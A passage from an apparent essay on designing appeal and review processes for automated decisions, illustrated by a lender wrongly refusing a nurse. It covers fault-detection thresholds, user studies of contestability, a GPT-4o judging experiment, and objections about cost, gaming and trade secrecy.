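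k / (a₁ × d × c)

With k = 5, a₁ = 0.2, d = 0.8 and perfect coding, this comes to about 31 people. If only 2 per cent appeal, the number rises to about 310. If reviewers also miscode half of the reversals, it rises to 625. The size of the fault doesn't appear in the formula, because a fault that affects more people also reaches the threshold sooner. The lender can protect people who never appeal by making appeals easier, training reviewers or coding more carefully. A lower threshold would help too, but would lead to more inquiries that find nothing.

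The formula assumes that the lender keeps a running total. If the lender restarts the count every quarter, it may never notice a problem when cases arrive slowly. With 300 wrong refusals a year and an appeal rate of 2 per cent, reviewers would reverse about 1.2 a quarter and would be very unlikely to reverse five in one quarter.

Counting is also the wrong method for a fault that one case can prove, such as Robodebt's averaging. The lender therefore needs a second trigger that lets a reviewer send a case straight to the developers if it appears to reveal an unlawful rule, a wrong formula or a missing input. The written reply matters here too, because without it the developers could carry on regardless, as the Australian department did.

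Suppose the search of past cases finds 290 refused applicants. The lender shouldn't approve them all, because some will have a bad record abroad or no record at all. It could invite them to submit their records, and refer new applications with empty files to an underwriter while the developers test a new input. To reach past applicants, the lender has to keep refused applications for a while, but the GDPR does not allow it to keep personal data longer than necessary. If the change log cites the inquiry, and the inquiry cites the nurse's file, an auditor can trace the new rule back to her complaint.

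### How researchers have tested the designs

Most of these proposals still rest on argument rather than testing. Almada, Sarra, and Kaminski and Urban reason from law, and the Dutch and European regulators draw on research about oversight but have not tried out a complete review process. The existing tests mainly measure what people think of a design.

Hirsch and colleagues showed their psychotherapy system to 21 counsellors and trainees and reported the results in *It's Hard to Argue with a Computer* (2018). The participants discussed how it might fit into their work, but also raised concerns about surveillance, misuse by employers and the apparent objectivity of a computer's score. This last concern is a problem for any design that relies on users to object, because people who assume the score is objective may not use the tools for disputing it.

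In 2020, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios ran a large online experiment comparing several forms of appeal against social media moderation decisions with no appeal at all. None of the appeals made people see the decision as fairer or more trustworthy, see the platform as more accountable, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision itself, but also to the use of automation, the platform's inconsistency and the purpose of moderation. An appeals form that covers only the individual decision may therefore miss some of people's objections to the system.

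Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people a loan scenario and varied the explanation, the human oversight and the chance to contest the decision. People considered the procedure fairer when they could contest the outcome, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and others asked people to choose between review processes, and participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. The two results are compatible, because people may want a human to handle their objection without caring much whether one monitored the software beforehand.

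Alfrink and colleagues tested their framework with the people who would have to run such systems. In 2023 they showed 17 civil servants in a large European city a video of a fictional camera car whose decisions residents could dispute. The interviews revealed practical problems, such as who would speak for residents, how disputes would fit with existing democratic procedures, and whether the city had enough skilled staff.

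None of these studies measured whether the design led to more correct decisions or to a better system. A lender could test the feedback steps by extending the AP's idea of planted errors. It could build a known fault into a copy of its model, run invented applications and appeals through the process, and record how many applications the copy wrongly refused before an inquiry opened. This test would show whether the process detects faults, but not whether managers would pay to repair them.

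### Appeals that software handles

Software could carry out many of these reviews. Lyons and colleagues warn that an algorithmic review might just produce the same decision again. A different model might approve the nurse, but by chance rather than because of her foreign record. A useful automated reviewer would have to read her evidence and be able to act on it.

Language models can read such evidence, and a 2025 experiment suggests how one might weigh it. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had considered in an earlier study. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court. The model followed precedent regardless of sympathy, which had influenced the judges. Attempts to make it behave more like the judges failed.

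A reviewer like this would be good at catching misapplied rules but might do less for a case the rules don't fit, like the nurse's. But sympathy is different from relevant new evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o would have ignored a foreign repayment record. Newer models are also much more capable, and a lender could instruct one to consider such records. The study by Worledge and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because its default-judgment assistant applied fixed rules to uncontested claims.

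Organisations have started to use AI to settle disputes, but with a person involved. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing, and a human arbitrator reviews its draft decision. Both sides in these cases have agreed to the process, so the cases do not show how well AI would handle an appeal against another automated system. If a company tests an automated reviewer against past decisions by its human reviewers, a high rate of agreement may only mean that the software has learned to repeat their mistakes.

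The DSA and Colorado's draft rules also limit how far companies can automate reviews. Sarra considers full automation unsuitable because each challenge depends on one person's circumstances, which statistical methods handle badly. This objection applies more strongly to a second credit score than to a language model that can read a letter. Almada would allow some automation, such as a trusted outside algorithm that checks a decision.

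### Cost, gaming, secrecy and burden

The most practical objection is that reviews take time and money. In the Australian submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed, Adobe pointed out that internal reviews could burden small businesses, and a university group feared that a sudden rush of objections might block decision-making altogether. AI may increase the number of appeals by making them easier to write. In 2025, for example, the start-up Counterforce Health offered American patients a free tool that drafts appeals against insurance denials.

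Almada replies that consulting people early prevents mistakes and so reduces the number of challenges. This is plausible, but he gives no figures to support it. The EDPS would match the effort to the risk. Under its checklist, two people independently review decisions with legal or other serious effects, while lighter checks are enough for less risky uses. A bank might need two reviewers before freezing someone's account, but only one for a small overdraft.

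Another objection is that people will game the system. If the lender explains which facts count, some applicants may invent them, and a foreign credit record is harder to check than a domestic one. Designers have paid less attention to this than to cost. The lender could make forgery difficult by requesting the record directly from the foreign credit agency. It could also explain the nurse's own result without publishing the model's full formula. Organisations can game the process too. Lyons and colleagues note that a company could word its explanations to discourage objections, and a target for fewer reversals would give reviewers a reason to uphold refusals.

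Trade secrets create a more direct conflict. Lyons and colleagues give the example of Houston's school district, which used a statistical score of pupils' progress to evaluate teachers and to dismiss some of them. The company that produced the score would not release its code or method. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that they had no meaningful way to challenge a dismissal.

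Some of the Australian submissions called for new laws to limit such secrecy. Almada's trusted algorithm would avoid the conflict, because it could check whether a company had followed its own rules without revealing them to the claimant. But it would not detect a problem with the lender's refusal of the nurse, since the lender followed its rules. She can make her case without the code if she knows that the model has no input for foreign loans. The Houston teachers needed more information because they disputed the method.

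The objection about burden is the most fundamental, because all these designs still depend on somebody complaining. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against a moderation decision and 245 had chosen not to. Some who did not appeal didn't know how, or expected no reply. Many who did appeal had trouble with the process, and some received no instructions or no answer.

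Designers reply that organisations should make appeals simple, let representatives act for people, and add independent oversight. Lyons and colleagues describe contestability as the last line of defence, after lawful design and consultation with the people affected. The search of past cases would also help, since the lender could use one nurse's letter to find 290 people who never wrote. But an organisation can build the first four steps, leave out the rest, and then use its appeals procedure as an excuse. The AI Now Institute, a research group cited by Lyons and colleagues, found that governments had resisted oversight and reform by claiming that ordinary appeals were enough to correct any errors.
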